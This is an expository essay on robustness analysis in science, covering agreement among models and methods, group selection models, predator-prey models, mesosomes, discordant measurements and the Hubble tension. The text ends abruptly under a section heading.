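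Mathematically equivalent formulations of a law do not provide independent evidence that it is true. Newton's law of gravity can be stated in terms of a force acting at a distance, a field, or a rule that selects one path out of all possible paths. These formulations are equivalent, so if the law is false, all of them are false. Having several of them does protect against slips in a derivation. It also helps physicists revise the theory, because a change that would ruin one formulation may be a small adjustment to another.

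Wimsatt used multiple connections to explain how scientists could successfully use theories that contained contradictions, as most theories he knew did. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a single one should ruin a theory. He suggested that when two assumptions conflict, doubt spreads to the results that depend on them, and then to whatever depends on those results, until it reaches results that have other support. Those results lose one source of support but keep the rest. Wimsatt offered this as a possible explanation, and he knew of nobody who had formalised or simulated it.

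Multiple connections also help scientists find faults. If scientists can calculate a quantity in only one way, they have no other result to check it against. With several calculations that use different hypotheses, the pattern of agreement and disagreement shows which hypothesis is likely to be at fault.

### Robustness as a test of what is real

People take a table to be real partly because its edges are in the same place whether they look at it, touch it or knock on it. Few illusions could fool all the senses in the same way. Wimsatt thought that scientists use the same criterion for things nobody can perceive directly. He thought it also explains why seventeenth-century philosophers placed shape and size in objects but colour and taste partly in the observer, since sight and touch can both detect a shape but only sight can detect a colour.

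Campbell had proposed using the criterion to decide whether social groups are real entities. Wimsatt's example was Martha McClintock's 1971 study of 135 women in college dormitories. He reported that their menstrual cycles fell into step within 17 groups, each made up of women who spent the most time together. One could therefore identify the groups from either the cycles or the friendships. But later researchers have mostly failed to find such synchrony, which makes this a poor example, because if the groups identified from the cycles are an artefact of the data, so is their match with the friendship groups.

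The criterion is also better at supporting claims that something exists than at refuting them. Jupiter's moons were real even though a telescope was the only way to detect them when Galileo first saw them.

### Twelve models with the same mistakes

All of these procedures are fallible, and Wimsatt was most worried about false agreement caused by a shared assumption or error, which he called "pseudorobustness". He noted that it was the basis of a strong criticism of IQ scales as measures of intelligence. His main example was group selection.

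Natural selection usually acts on differences between individuals, but group selection would act on differences between groups. For example, if the members of some groups limited their own breeding, those groups might last longer or found more new groups than others. After George Williams attacked the idea in 1966, most leading theorists came to doubt that group selection mattered. By 1978 biologists had published at least twelve mathematical models of it. The models allowed for group selection in principle, but almost all predicted that it would matter only under extreme conditions rarely found in nature. Because most of the models' simplifying assumptions differed, and some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, this prediction looked like a robust theorem.

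Michael Wade tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles. It had strong effects, and over a wide range of conditions it could overwhelm individual selection that pushed the other way. This led Wade to re-examine the models in a 1978 review. He found five common assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Wimsatt reports that all five were unrealistic and that each by itself made group selection much weaker.

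One of them concerned the founding of new groups. *Group selection on a quantitative character* (Slatkin and Wade 1978) uses the term "migrant pool" for the case in which migrants from all groups mix and colonists drawn at random from the mixture fill the vacant sites. If half the groups consist of 80% cooperators and half of 20%, and all contribute equally, the pool contains 50% cooperators. With 25 founders per group, chance makes new groups differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points, whereas the old groups differed from it by 30. The variance between groups therefore falls to a ninth of its earlier value, which leaves little for group selection to act on. If the founders of each new group came from one old group, most of the difference between groups would survive. Wimsatt compares the migrant pool to blending inheritance, in which offspring are averages of their parents, and which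 Ronald Fisher had shown in 1930 makes evolution practically impossible.

Groups in the models also tended to differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction have a far greater effect on selection. In many models a single gene determined the trait, whereas several genes affected the traits evolving in Wade's beetles. The models commonly assumed that individual and group selection pull in opposite directions, which Wimsatt thought untenable for traits that depend on several genes.

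Biologists on both sides made these assumptions, so partisanship cannot explain them. Wimsatt blamed habits of reductionist modelling. People who think of a group as a collection of individuals describe the individuals with some care but simplify how groups form and reproduce. A common pool of migrants looks harmless to them, though it looks strange to anyone who thinks of groups as having offspring. Wimsatt's remedy was to check a model's assumptions from the levels of organisation above and below it.

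If the shared assumptions are enough to produce the conclusion, a model that contains them will produce it whether or not group selection matters in nature. The model's result then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and twelve such models provide no more evidence than one. This problem is hard to see in advance because Levins's method also uses models that share an assumption and differ in the rest. Levins stated the shared assumption and had reasons to believe it, but in the debate over group selection, Wade listed the shared assumptions only after his beetle experiments had contradicted the models.

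Wimsatt concluded that the verdict against group selection was incorrect, but his evidence supports a narrower claim. The beetle experiments showed that group selection can be powerful in the laboratory, and the review showed that the models gave no good reason to think it weak elsewhere, but neither showed how often it matters in the wild. Biologists and philosophers still dispute that question, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*. Edward O. Wilson, whom Wimsatt had listed among the leading sceptics, later changed his position. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, he and David Sloan Wilson attribute part of sociobiology's theoretical disarray to biologists' reluctance to revisit the 1960s rejection of group selection.

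## The 1993 objection and the defence of robustness analysis for models

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993), Orzack and Sober took Levins to be claiming that a result's robustness is evidence for its truth, separate from any observation. They did not believe that such evidence exists. Biologists can show that several models share a result without observing any animals, whereas Perrin's thirteen methods could have disagreed if the experiments had come out differently.

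Orzack and Sober take a robust theorem to be a statement R that every model in a set logically implies. If biologists know that at least one of the models is true, they can conclude that R is true, even if they cannot tell which one is. If they know that all the models are false, the models' agreement is no evidence for R, because false assumptions can imply false conclusions as well as true ones. If they do not know whether any of the models is true, it is unclear why agreement should count as evidence.

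Even if we don't know whether any of the models is true, R is at least as probable as the claim that one of them is, because R is true whenever any of them is. If three rival models each had a 10% chance of being true, R would have a probability of at least 30%. But biologists simplify every model they build, so the chance that any of them is true in all its details is practically zero. Levins designed his method for models that everyone knows to be false, and Orzack and Sober found no value in agreement among such models.

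They also objected that Levins had called the models "independent lies" without defining independence. Conditional independence, as defined for reports, does not easily apply to models, because the facts do not influence what a model implies. Rival models are not logically independent either, since if one is true the others are false.

### Levins's reply

Levins replied in the same issue of the journal with *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993). He complained that a logician counts a partly false model as false, whereas most scientific models are partly true and partly false. The problem is to find out what follows from the true part.

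He split each model into a core, C, which all the models share, and a variable part, V, which differs from model to model. Suppose C and V₁ together imply a result R, and so do C and V₂. Then C implies R as long as either V₁ or V₂ holds. If the variable parts cover every admissible possibility, one of them must hold, so C implies R by itself. For example, if a result follows both when prey can hide from predators and when they cannot, biologists do not need to know whether the prey can hide.

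This complete case is closer to Orzack and Sober's argument than Levins suggested. If C is true and the variable parts leave nothing out, one of the models is true, and Orzack and Sober accepted the method in that situation. Levins's new argument concerns the usual situation, in which nobody can list every possibility. He argued that the more widely the variable parts range, the more confident biologists can be that C usually implies R. He admitted that this is not very exciting as mathematics but thought it might be good biology. He described the search for robust theorems as a way to learn "how much we can get away with not knowing, and still understand the system".

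Levins denied that he was offering a route to truth without observation. Biologists use observations to choose the core and the plausible variable parts, and later to test the predictions. He still did not define independence, but he did say that the models should differ as much as possible in everything except the core. A set of models can meet this demand for coverage without being independent in any statistical sense.

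### The Volterra principle

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, accepted that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models. He thought it did not account for how biologists choose their models or what kind of result they look for, and he showed this with predator-prey models.

Predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain why, and arrived at a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had found independently:

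dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey would grow at rate r without predators, and the predators would die off at rate m without prey. Predators capture prey at rate a and turn captured prey into offspring at rate b.

In this model both populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Over a full cycle each population returns to its starting size, so its growth per head averages zero. For the prey, growth per head is r − aP, so the average number of predators is r/a. For the predators it is abV − m, so the average number of prey is m/(ab). The average number of predators therefore depends on how fast the prey grow, and the average number of prey on how fast the predators die.

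Suppose that r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. Both populations then average 10. If a farmer applies a poison that kills both species, lowering r to 0.9 and raising m to 0.6, the prey average rises to 12, even though the poison kills prey, and the predator average falls to 9. If the poison killed only prey, the prey would still average 10, and the predators would fall to 9 for lack of food.

According to the Volterra principle, killing predators and prey alike shifts the balance towards the prey. Fishing, like poison, kills both, so less fishing should shift the balance towards the predators. If r rises to 1.1 and m falls to 0.4, the model gives 11 predators and 8 prey, a shift in the same direction as the one in the Adriatic.

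Weisberg then made the model more realistic to test whether the principle still held. He first added crowding by multiplying the prey's growth rate by (1 − V/K), where K is the number of prey the environment can support. With even a small amount of crowding, the endless cycles disappear and both populations settle at fixed sizes. He next assumed that a predator gets full and can catch at most c prey per unit time, which replaces the catch aV with c(1 − e^(−aV/c)). The table shows the effect of the same poison in all three models, with K = 50 and c = 2.

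| Model | Prey: before → after poison | Predators: before → after poison | Predators per prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | 10.0 → 12.0 | 10.0 → 9.0 | 1.00 → 0.75 |
| With crowding | 10.0 → 12.0 | 8.0 → 6.8 | 0.80 → 0.57 |
| With crowding and full predators | 13.9 → 18.3 | 10.0 → 8.7 | 0.72 → 0.48 |

With some other values, the populations in the last model cycle instead of settling, which makes the analysis harder, but Weisberg reports that the prey still gain relative to the predators. So the effect of the poison, unlike the endless cycles, is not an artefact of the simplest model.

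### From a shared result to a robust theorem

In Weisberg's account, modellers first find a result shared by a sufficiently varied group of models, then look for a structure that all the models contain and that produces the result. In simple cases, this structure is the same piece of mathematics in each model, and modellers can prove that it produces the result. In others, the models represent a similar cause in different ways, and scientists have to judge whether the structures are alike. In the predator-prey models, the common structure is that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.

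So far this is only mathematics. The modeller has to interpret it by saying what the symbols stand for in a real population, and then vary the situation to find out what would break the link between structure and result. The outcome is a robust theorem of this form:

Other things being equal, if [common causal structure] is present, then [shared result] will occur.

The Volterra principle's condition is essential. Suppose hawks defend territories and newcomers replace any that die, so a valley always holds exactly five. In the model with crowding, the prey settle at K(1 − 5a/r), which is 25 before the poison and 22 after it. The poison reduces the prey because neither the prey's growth nor the hawks' deaths affects the number of hawks. This is not a counterexample to the principle, since the condition is not met, but a farmer who relied on the principle in that valley would be wrong.

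Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, tested the principle further and distinguished three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the parameter values change. In the original equations, the Volterra principle holds for any positive values of r, m, a and b, as the formulas for the averages show. A result has structural robustness if it still holds when the mechanisms in the model change, such as when crowding is added, and representational robustness if it still holds in a different type of model.

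For the last of these, they used two individual-based models, which are computer simulations that track each animal separately. This is a considerable change because a population in the equations can shrink to a thousandth of an animal and recover, while in a simulation of individuals it dies out. The principle proved robust in all three ways.

### What supports the theorem?

Weisberg agreed with Orzack and Sober that examining models cannot confirm anything by itself. He thought a robust theorem gets its support from low-level confirmation, his term for evidence that a kind of mathematics can adequately represent a kind of system. Biologists have successfully described populations with differential equations, so when they find that one feature of the equations produces another, they can expect the corresponding cause in nature to have the corresponding effect.

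He compared two predictions about a population that has grown logistically, levelling off towards a limit, for 20 generations. It is risky to predict that the population will keep growing this way, but much safer to predict that, if it does, the logistic equation will still describe it. Robust theorems are safe in the same way because they are also conditional.

To predict what a poison will do in a particular field, a biologist also has to know that the condition holds there and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg thought it best to check this directly, but data are often scarce where people use robustness analysis. He suggested that models could partly make up for the missing data. He argued that if all the models in a sufficiently varied set contain a certain structure, the real system they represent very probably contains it too.

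The debate over group selection makes this last inference hard to accept, because twelve otherwise varied models in that debate shared unrealistic assumptions. Modellers can all include a structure because it keeps the mathematics manageable or they learned it from the same textbook. When they do, the variety of their other assumptions is little evidence about nature.

### The false assumptions that remain

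Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not confirmation. Modellers never replace all their false assumptions, and a remaining one may be producing the result, so a robust theorem cannot establish a causal mechanism. All three models in the table, for instance, assume that predators breed as soon as they eat and that the two populations mix evenly. Varying the crowding and the predators' appetite does not test either assumption.

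One of their targets was a 2010 account of economics by Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, who distinguished substantial assumptions, about the causes that interest the economist, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable. In Paul Krugman's 1991 model of economic geography, for example, manufacturing concentrates in one region if economies of scale are strong enough and transport is cheap enough. Krugman also assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, so that he didn't have to model a transport industry. Nobody believes this, but other economists have since derived the concentration of industry without it.

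Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni replied to the criticism by arguing that economists can learn something without removing every false assumption. Each time economists derive the same result from the same substantial assumptions but different tractability assumptions, they have more reason to think that the substantial ones produce it. *Idealizations and Partitions* (Fuller and Schulz 2021) also defends the method against Odenbaugh and Alexandrova. It argues that robustness analysis can provide confirmation when the idealisations cover the space of possibilities in the right way, a condition close to the complete case in Levins's reply.

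Other critics doubted that agreement among models resembles agreement among experiments. In 2012 James Justus rejected the argument that models confirm a shared result in the way that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis. In the same year Wybo Houkes and Krist Vaesen objected that Weisberg's three kinds of robustness differ in form and purpose, so establishing one does not establish the others. For the Volterra principle, for example, a short formula covers all possible values of r and m, but no formula covers all possible mechanisms, and there is no list of all the ways to represent a population.

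Some philosophers took a middle position. Patrick Forber argued in 2010 that robustness analysis narrows the possibilities before empirical testing begins. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, called it a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

### Is agreement among models a coincidence?

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defined two tractability assumptions as independent if learning that a result can be derived from the core and one of them does not change how likely we think it is that the result can be derived from the core and the other. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objected that it obviously does change this expectation. Both derivations use the core, so success with one makes success with the other more likely. In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen accepted this criticism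 of his earlier work but denied that the benefit of robustness had ever depended on independence.

Harris also criticised the intuition behind the account, which is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if several models led to the same false conclusion. Salmon argued this way about Perrin's measurements, but models with a common core may agree because of that core, whether or not anything in nature corresponds to it.

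Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that agreement among models can confirm a hypothesis, just as agreement among experiments can, and that how much it confirms depends on the same factors in both cases. This is plausible when scientists have built their models from evidence. If ecologists measure how often predators catch prey and put the measurements into a model, its predictions depend partly on what the animals do. Several such models, based on different measurements, are more like Perrin's methods than like Levins's equations. But then the measurements provide the support, and models that rest on the same measurements share any errors in them.

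### Learning from a derivation

Orzack and Sober returned to the subject in 2025 with Brian McLoone, arguing that accounts of confirmation by robustness require scientists to update their beliefs on tautologies. If a given set of assumptions implies R, that implication is a fact of logic, and a perfectly rational reasoner would already have given it a probability of 1. Learning something that already has a probability of 1 changes no other probability.

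Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that scientists do not know what their assumptions imply until someone does the derivation, so they can learn from it. He proposes two rules. If scientists derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that each of those assumptions is needed for the result. If they derive the result without a certain assumption, they should lower their confidence that it was needed, usually to zero.

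Without the second rule, anyone could add the claim that the moon is made of green cheese to a model and count the same result as derived from a new combination of assumptions. Scientists have already derived the result without that claim, so they know the claim contributes nothing. Lehtinen adds that a derivation is informative only if it removes an assumption that somebody thought might matter. Repeating a derivation teaches nothing, even though repeating an experiment may be informative.

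For example, suppose a biologist has seen only the first derivation of the Volterra principle. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the principle comes from the way predators and prey control each other. She gives 30% to the assumption that prey cannot hide, 20% to the assumption that crowding does not affect the predators, and 10% to something nobody has thought of varying. A model in which prey can hide then gives the same result. This rules out the hiding assumption as the source, and her confidence in mutual control rises to 40/70, or about 57%. If a model with crowded predators also gives the result, her confidence rises to 40/50, or 80%.

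The other 20% belongs to the unexamined assumption, whose probability has doubled along with the core's. Lehtinen's first rule likewise raises confidence in every assumption the models share, including the false ones, so the biologist needs other knowledge to tell which shared assumption is the real cause.

She still has to apply the theorem. If she is 60% sure that the insects in a certain orchard control each other in this way, and this is independent of her doubt about the theorem, then the whole argument for her prediction holds with a probability of 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. More models could at best raise the 0.8 to 1, which would bring the total to 60%. To get beyond that, she has to study the orchard. Agreement among models can therefore show what a claim depends on and raise confidence in a conditional theorem, but it cannot show that the condition holds.

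Robustness can, however, affect which claims existing evidence supports. In *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness* (2016), Lehtinen granted that robustness adds nothing to the direct evidence for a result but argued that it can add indirect support. The wartime catches from the Adriatic are evidence for the model that predicts them, but they do not show which of its assumptions the prediction depends on. If further models show that it depends on the mutual control of the two populations and not, say, on the absence of hiding places, then the catches support the assumption of mutual control. They also lend some support to that assumption's other consequences, such as the effect of an untried poison. Lehtinen applies this argument mainly to climate models, whose success with past temperatures may support their forecasts in the same way.

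He claims only that robustness increases such support, and he concedes that the increase may never be very large. Further modelling can also remove that support. If someone derived the wartime shift towards predators from a model in which the two populations did not control each other, the catches would no longer be a reason to believe that the populations do.

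## When independent-looking methods share an error or disagree

Methods of observation can share a mistake just as models can. From the mid-1950s, electron microscopists saw a bag-shaped structure of folded membrane inside certain bacteria. They called it the mesosome, and many took it for a working part of the cell. They saw it in specimens they had prepared in various ways, and they cited this as evidence that it was real. By the early 1980s, most of them had concluded that their methods of preparing the specimens had produced it.

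### The mesosome

Water boils away in the vacuum of an electron microscope, so microscopists usually fixed the bacteria with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide, replaced the water with resin, and then cut and stained thin slices. They still saw mesosomes when they changed the stain or the resin. When others froze the cells rapidly without a chemical fixative, they saw few or no mesosomes. The agreement across stains and resins did rule out some errors, such as an effect of one particular stain. But if fixation makes the membrane fold, the folds will be there whichever stain is used, so trying more stains could not distinguish a real mesosome from a product of fixation.

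In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used this episode to test robustness analysis and concluded that the method failed. He argued that the microscopists did not use robustness to choose between conflicting images, and that they would not have been justified in doing so. To tell whether a preparation preserves a cell faithfully, microscopists have to know what the cell looks like, which the images were supposed to show.

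Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that Rasmussen had read too little of the research literature. On Culp's fuller reading, the more robust body of data ultimately counted against the mesosome, and microscopists used robustness, with good reason, to identify it as an artefact. Robert Hudson, who also denies that Perrin relied on robustness, gave a third account in *Mesosomes* (1999). He thinks the microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", in which they first decided which procedures were reliable and then believed their results.

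In 2001, Rasmussen answered his critics by arguing that principles like robustness are so general that scientists on opposite sides of a controversy apply them in incompatible ways. He also argued that the versions they use can change within a few years and can determine which side wins.

Culp's account is plausible for the end of the controversy but not for its beginning. In the early 1960s, a count of techniques would have favoured the view that mesosomes were real. The evidence against them became more robust than the evidence for them once it included methods without chemical fixation, but microscopists had to understand fixation to see that omitting it mattered more than changing the stain. Hudson is right that this took knowledge of how each procedure works. But microscopists acquired some of that knowledge by comparing procedures and finding that mesosomes appeared or disappeared depending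 on the fixative. This is the part of robustness analysis that Wimsatt put in his third and fourth steps.

A larger change of method would have been a better test from the start. Nederbragt (2003), who also uses the mesosome as an example, discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's suggestion that biochemists investigate the dense bodies that microscopists see in blood platelets. A biochemical test can also go wrong, but it is less likely to go wrong in the same way as a micrograph.

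### Evidence that disagrees or has no common scale

In the mesosome case, the agreement was at least easy to see. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that this is unusual. He accepts that robustness may be valuable when all the evidence agrees, but says that different techniques applied to the same question often give discordant results. Advice to trust what the methods agree on doesn't help in those cases.

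Stegenga also points out that different kinds of evidence may have no common scale. In a later chapter, he gives the example of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, whose supporters cited matching fossils on different continents, matching layers of rock, and the jigsaw fit of the coastlines. Two thermometer readings differ by a number of degrees, but a gap between two coastlines is a distance and a fossil match is a judgement about species, so nobody can subtract one from the other. To say that a fossil and a coastline agree, a geologist has to interpret both in terms of the theory, and an opponent may interpret them differently.

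The likelihood ratio in principle provides a common scale for every kind of evidence, but scientists have to estimate the ratios, and when lines of evidence conflict, the result depends heavily on those estimates. Suppose one scientist estimates that one line of evidence favours a hypothesis by 10 to 1 and that a second, conditionally independent line counts against it by 5 to 1. Together they favour the hypothesis by 2 to 1. A colleague who estimates the first at 5 to 1 and the second at 10 to 1 will conclude that the evidence is 2 to 1 against it. If both lines had favoured the hypothesis with these same strengths, both scientists would have arrived at 50 to 1 in its favour.

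Stegenga has called robustness "worse than useless" when methods disagree. Drawing on clinical research, Hey replies in *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2015) that robustness can also be an aim of inquiry. Scientists who want their methods to agree have a reason to find out why they do not. This is the best answer to Stegenga, and the plate speeds support it, because geologists traced most of the 6% gap to faulty dates instead of averaging the two values.

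The reply has two limits. It describes what researchers should do next, so it gives little guidance to someone who has to act on discordant evidence now. Also, researchers who aim at agreement may stop looking for errors once they reach it. Several measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value about 17 km/s too low, an error several times the uncertainty physicists attached to it. Experimenters whose result matched the accepted value had little reason to keep checking.

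### How often measurements disagree

Physicists usually publish a measurement with an uncertainty, so one can check how often two results differ by more than their uncertainties allow. Youden, a statistical consultant to the US National Bureau of Standards, explained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) why this happens so often. A laboratory often estimates its error from the scatter of repeated observations under controlled conditions. An error that stays the same throughout, such as one from a badly calibrated scale, doesn't add to the scatter, so the estimate omits it. When two laboratories compared their values, the difference was usually a large multiple of the error either had stated.

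Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, studied past measurements of constants such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Their "surprise index" is the share of new results that differ from the old value by more than 2.3 times its reported standard deviation. The index should be about 2%, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, give the actual range as about 10% to 40%.

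Errors in the new results would account for some of these surprises. If a new measurement were as uncertain as the old one, it would fall outside the limits about 10% of the time even if both uncertainties were correct. But later measurements are usually more precise, and one with half the old uncertainty should fall outside only 4% of the time. The physicists' record looks more like the results of psychological experiments in which people state ranges they are 98% sure contain some quantity. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, the true value typically lies outside the range in 20% to 45% of cases. Weather forecasters do much better, because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right.

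By contrast, measurements of one of Henrion and Fischhoff's constants agreed more closely than expected. The constant was the ratio between the ohm as physicists define it and the ohm as the National Bureau of Standards maintained it. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports that, given their stated errors, the measurements had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering so closely around 1. The laboratories may have overstated their errors, or some of them may have known what answer to expect.

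In *Not Normal*, a much larger study that covers medicine as well as physics, Bailey (2016) collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties. For example, 100 ± 3 and 115 ± 4 differ by 15 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so they disagree by 3 standard uncertainties. If errors followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, and scientists estimated them correctly, the shares would be those in the last row.

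| Field | Measurements | Quantities | Differ by more than 2 | By more than 3 | By more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5,580 | 310 | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 864 | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 1,437 | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 617 | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Fundamental constants | 320 | 7 | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
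| Normal distribution | – | – | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Multiplying all the uncertainties by a fixed factor would not fix this. In particle physics, a factor of about 1.4 would account for the 16% of pairs that differ by more than 2 standard uncertainties. But with that factor, only about 0.05% of pairs should differ by more than 5, and the observed share is about fifty times higher. Most stated uncertainties are roughly right, but a minority of results are wrong by far more than their stated uncertainties imply.

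Bailey traced some of the large errors. A German team's value for Newton's gravitational constant was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and the cause, a false assumption about a piece of their equipment, took eight years to find. Several American measurements of nuclear half-lives were wrong because a ring that held the samples had slowly slipped over 35 years. In 1999 a Japanese team determined Avogadro's number from silicon crystals and missed by about 9 standard uncertainties because the silicon was not quite uniform. An American laboratory brought in a new team to examine its discordant value of Planck's constant and never found the cause.

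Researchers try to catch such errors by varying the time, place, instrument or assumptions and seeing whether the result changes. In Bailey's simple model of how large errors escape these checks, large errors become rarer as the number of independent checks rises, and their observed frequencies correspond to no more than about four checks for a typical result. This estimate depends on an assumption about how common errors of each size are before checking, but it fits his view that truly independent checks are hard to achieve because different measurements of one quantity always share some people, apparatus, theory or methods.

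The comparisons between laboratories had the worst record, although national, university and commercial laboratories were measuring the same samples at almost the same time. The laboratories did not know what value to expect or what the others had found. Elsewhere in physics, measurements published close together are more likely to agree, which suggests that expectations or common methods make results more similar. Some of the better agreement in the other rows may therefore be false, but the fields differ in other ways too, so we cannot tell from the table how much. Expectations are not needed to explain some of the laboratories' errors, such as one report that a water sample's radioactivity was 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

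Bailey's figures also reveal only errors that differ between measurements, because an error shared by two laboratories cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The best record in his data belonged to physical standards measured by six leading national laboratories, which share methods and regularly compare results. He cautions that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. The standard method may be biased, and researchers may discover this only when someone introduces a new one. For example, when physicists learned to count the atoms in a silicon crystal, their results were inconsistent with those from the balances they had been using to redefine the kilogram.

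### The Hubble constant

Astronomers are trying to explain a large disagreement about the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. Its unit is kilometres per second per megaparsec, where a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years. If the constant is 70, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at 7,000 km/s.

The local route measures distances to galaxies and compares them with how fast the galaxies recede. Astronomers measure these distances with a sequence of methods called the distance ladder. They find the nearest distances by geometry and use them to calibrate Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period indicates their true brightness. They then use Cepheids to calibrate type Ia supernovae, exploding stars visible much further away. The other route uses the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Astronomers fit the standard cosmological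 model, ΛCDM, to its pattern of warm and cool spots to infer a present expansion rate.

*The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise local value, 73.50 ± 0.81, whereas the background radiation gives 67.24 ± 0.35. The local value is 9% higher, a difference of 7.1 standard uncertainties. If the errors are normally distributed, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a trillion comparisons.

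In Bailey's sample of fundamental constants, about 3% of pairs of measurements differed by more than 10 standard uncertainties and 8% by more than 5. Much of that comes from the gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, but gaps as large as 7.1 do occur between measurements that later turn out to contain a mistake. Astronomers also have a poor record with the Hubble constant. *Hubble tensions* (2022) explains that before about 2000 they usually estimated their errors without comparing independent methods, and usually ignored systematic errors altogether. So the size of the gap is weaker evidence for new physics than it looks, and much depends on how well astronomers have searched for a shared error.

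Casertano and colleagues designed their study for this search. About 40 specialists, including members of competing groups, met in Bern in March 2025. They voted on which distance indicators to treat as first-rank before calculating anything, and they agreed to publish whatever value came out. If a group declined to take part, they used its published data.

Casertano and colleagues then had to deal with overlap, because many published values of the Hubble constant use the same nearby galaxies for calibration. If ten distance ladders each have an independent error of 1.5% and share a calibration error of 1%, treating them as fully independent gives an error of 0.6% for their average. The correct figure is 1.1%, because averaging cannot reduce the shared error. The team therefore combined the individual distance measurements rather than the final values, and tracked which measurements shared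 a calibration.

The network also made it possible to leave out one method at a time. Removing either of the main intermediate methods, which use Cepheids and the brightest red giant stars, hardly changed the result. Replacing the type Ia supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies moved the result by less than 0.1 but doubled its uncertainty. Even then, the gap would be nearly 4 standard uncertainties. A mistake in only one of these methods therefore cannot explain the disagreement.

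A mistake in the geometric distances could go undetected in all three tests. To bring the local value down to 67.24, all the distances would have to be 9% too short. The network has three kinds of geometric anchor: parallaxes of Cepheids in the Milky Way, pairs of eclipsing stars in two neighbouring galaxies, and masers, which are microwave-emitting gas clouds, orbiting the centre of a fourth galaxy. The three kinds have little in common, so the same 9% error in all of them would be a strange coincidence.

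### Third methods

A third method is most useful if it needs neither the ladder nor the early universe. Some galaxies with the same microwave-emitting gas are distant enough that astronomers can use it to measure the Hubble constant directly. In 2020 Dominic Pesce and colleagues did this and obtained 73.9 ± 3.0. That matches the local value, but it is only about 2 standard uncertainties from the early-universe value. It is also not a wholly separate confirmation, because Casertano and colleagues include such galaxies in their network.

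Gravitational lenses provide another method. A quasar is a bright galactic centre whose light varies. If a massive galaxy lies in front of one, the galaxy's gravity can bend the quasar's light into several images. The light in each image takes a different path, so when the quasar flickers, the images flicker days or weeks apart. The delay depends on the distances involved, and therefore on the Hubble constant, but also on how mass is distributed in the lensing galaxy. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), the latest analysis of such delays, concludes that they are not yet precise enough to settle the dispute alone.

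The researchers therefore combined the lenses with other evidence from the later universe, such as the masers and the ages of globular clusters, some of the oldest groups of stars. They repeated the calculation without supernova data, without the network's value, and without any part of the distance ladder, to see whether an unknown error in any one source could be responsible.

The ages of stars provide another test of the higher value. In the standard model, with the usual proportions of matter and dark energy, an expansion rate of 67.24 makes the universe about 13.8 billion years old, and a rate of 73.50 makes it about 12.6 billion. If astronomers showed that some stars are older than 12.6 billion years, the local measurements and the model could not both be right.

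The model is also the main assumption that the early-universe methods share. One of them does not use the pattern in the background radiation, which guards against mistakes in analysing it. This method combines the amounts of light elements that formed in the first minutes with the typical spacing of galaxies, and gives 68.51 ± 0.58, which is 5.0 standard uncertainties below the local value. But like the method based on the background radiation, it uses ΛCDM to calculate how far sound waves travelled through the hot gas of the early universe. If an unknown process had shortened that distance, both results would be too low, and their agreement would be misleading in the same way as that of the stained bacteria. The local measurements and the early-universe observations could then all be correct.

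## What probability theory says about varied evidence

Ten distance ladders that share a calibration provide less evidence than ten with separate calibrations. Astronomers can calculate how much less if they know how strongly the ladders' errors are correlated.

Suppose first that there is no correlation beyond what the truth of the hypothesis explains. A hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and three conditionally independent reports support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The ratios multiply, so the odds become

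1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16,

or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stop at 1 to 1. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be 94% sure of a claim that the evidence leaves at 50%.

### The effective number of sources

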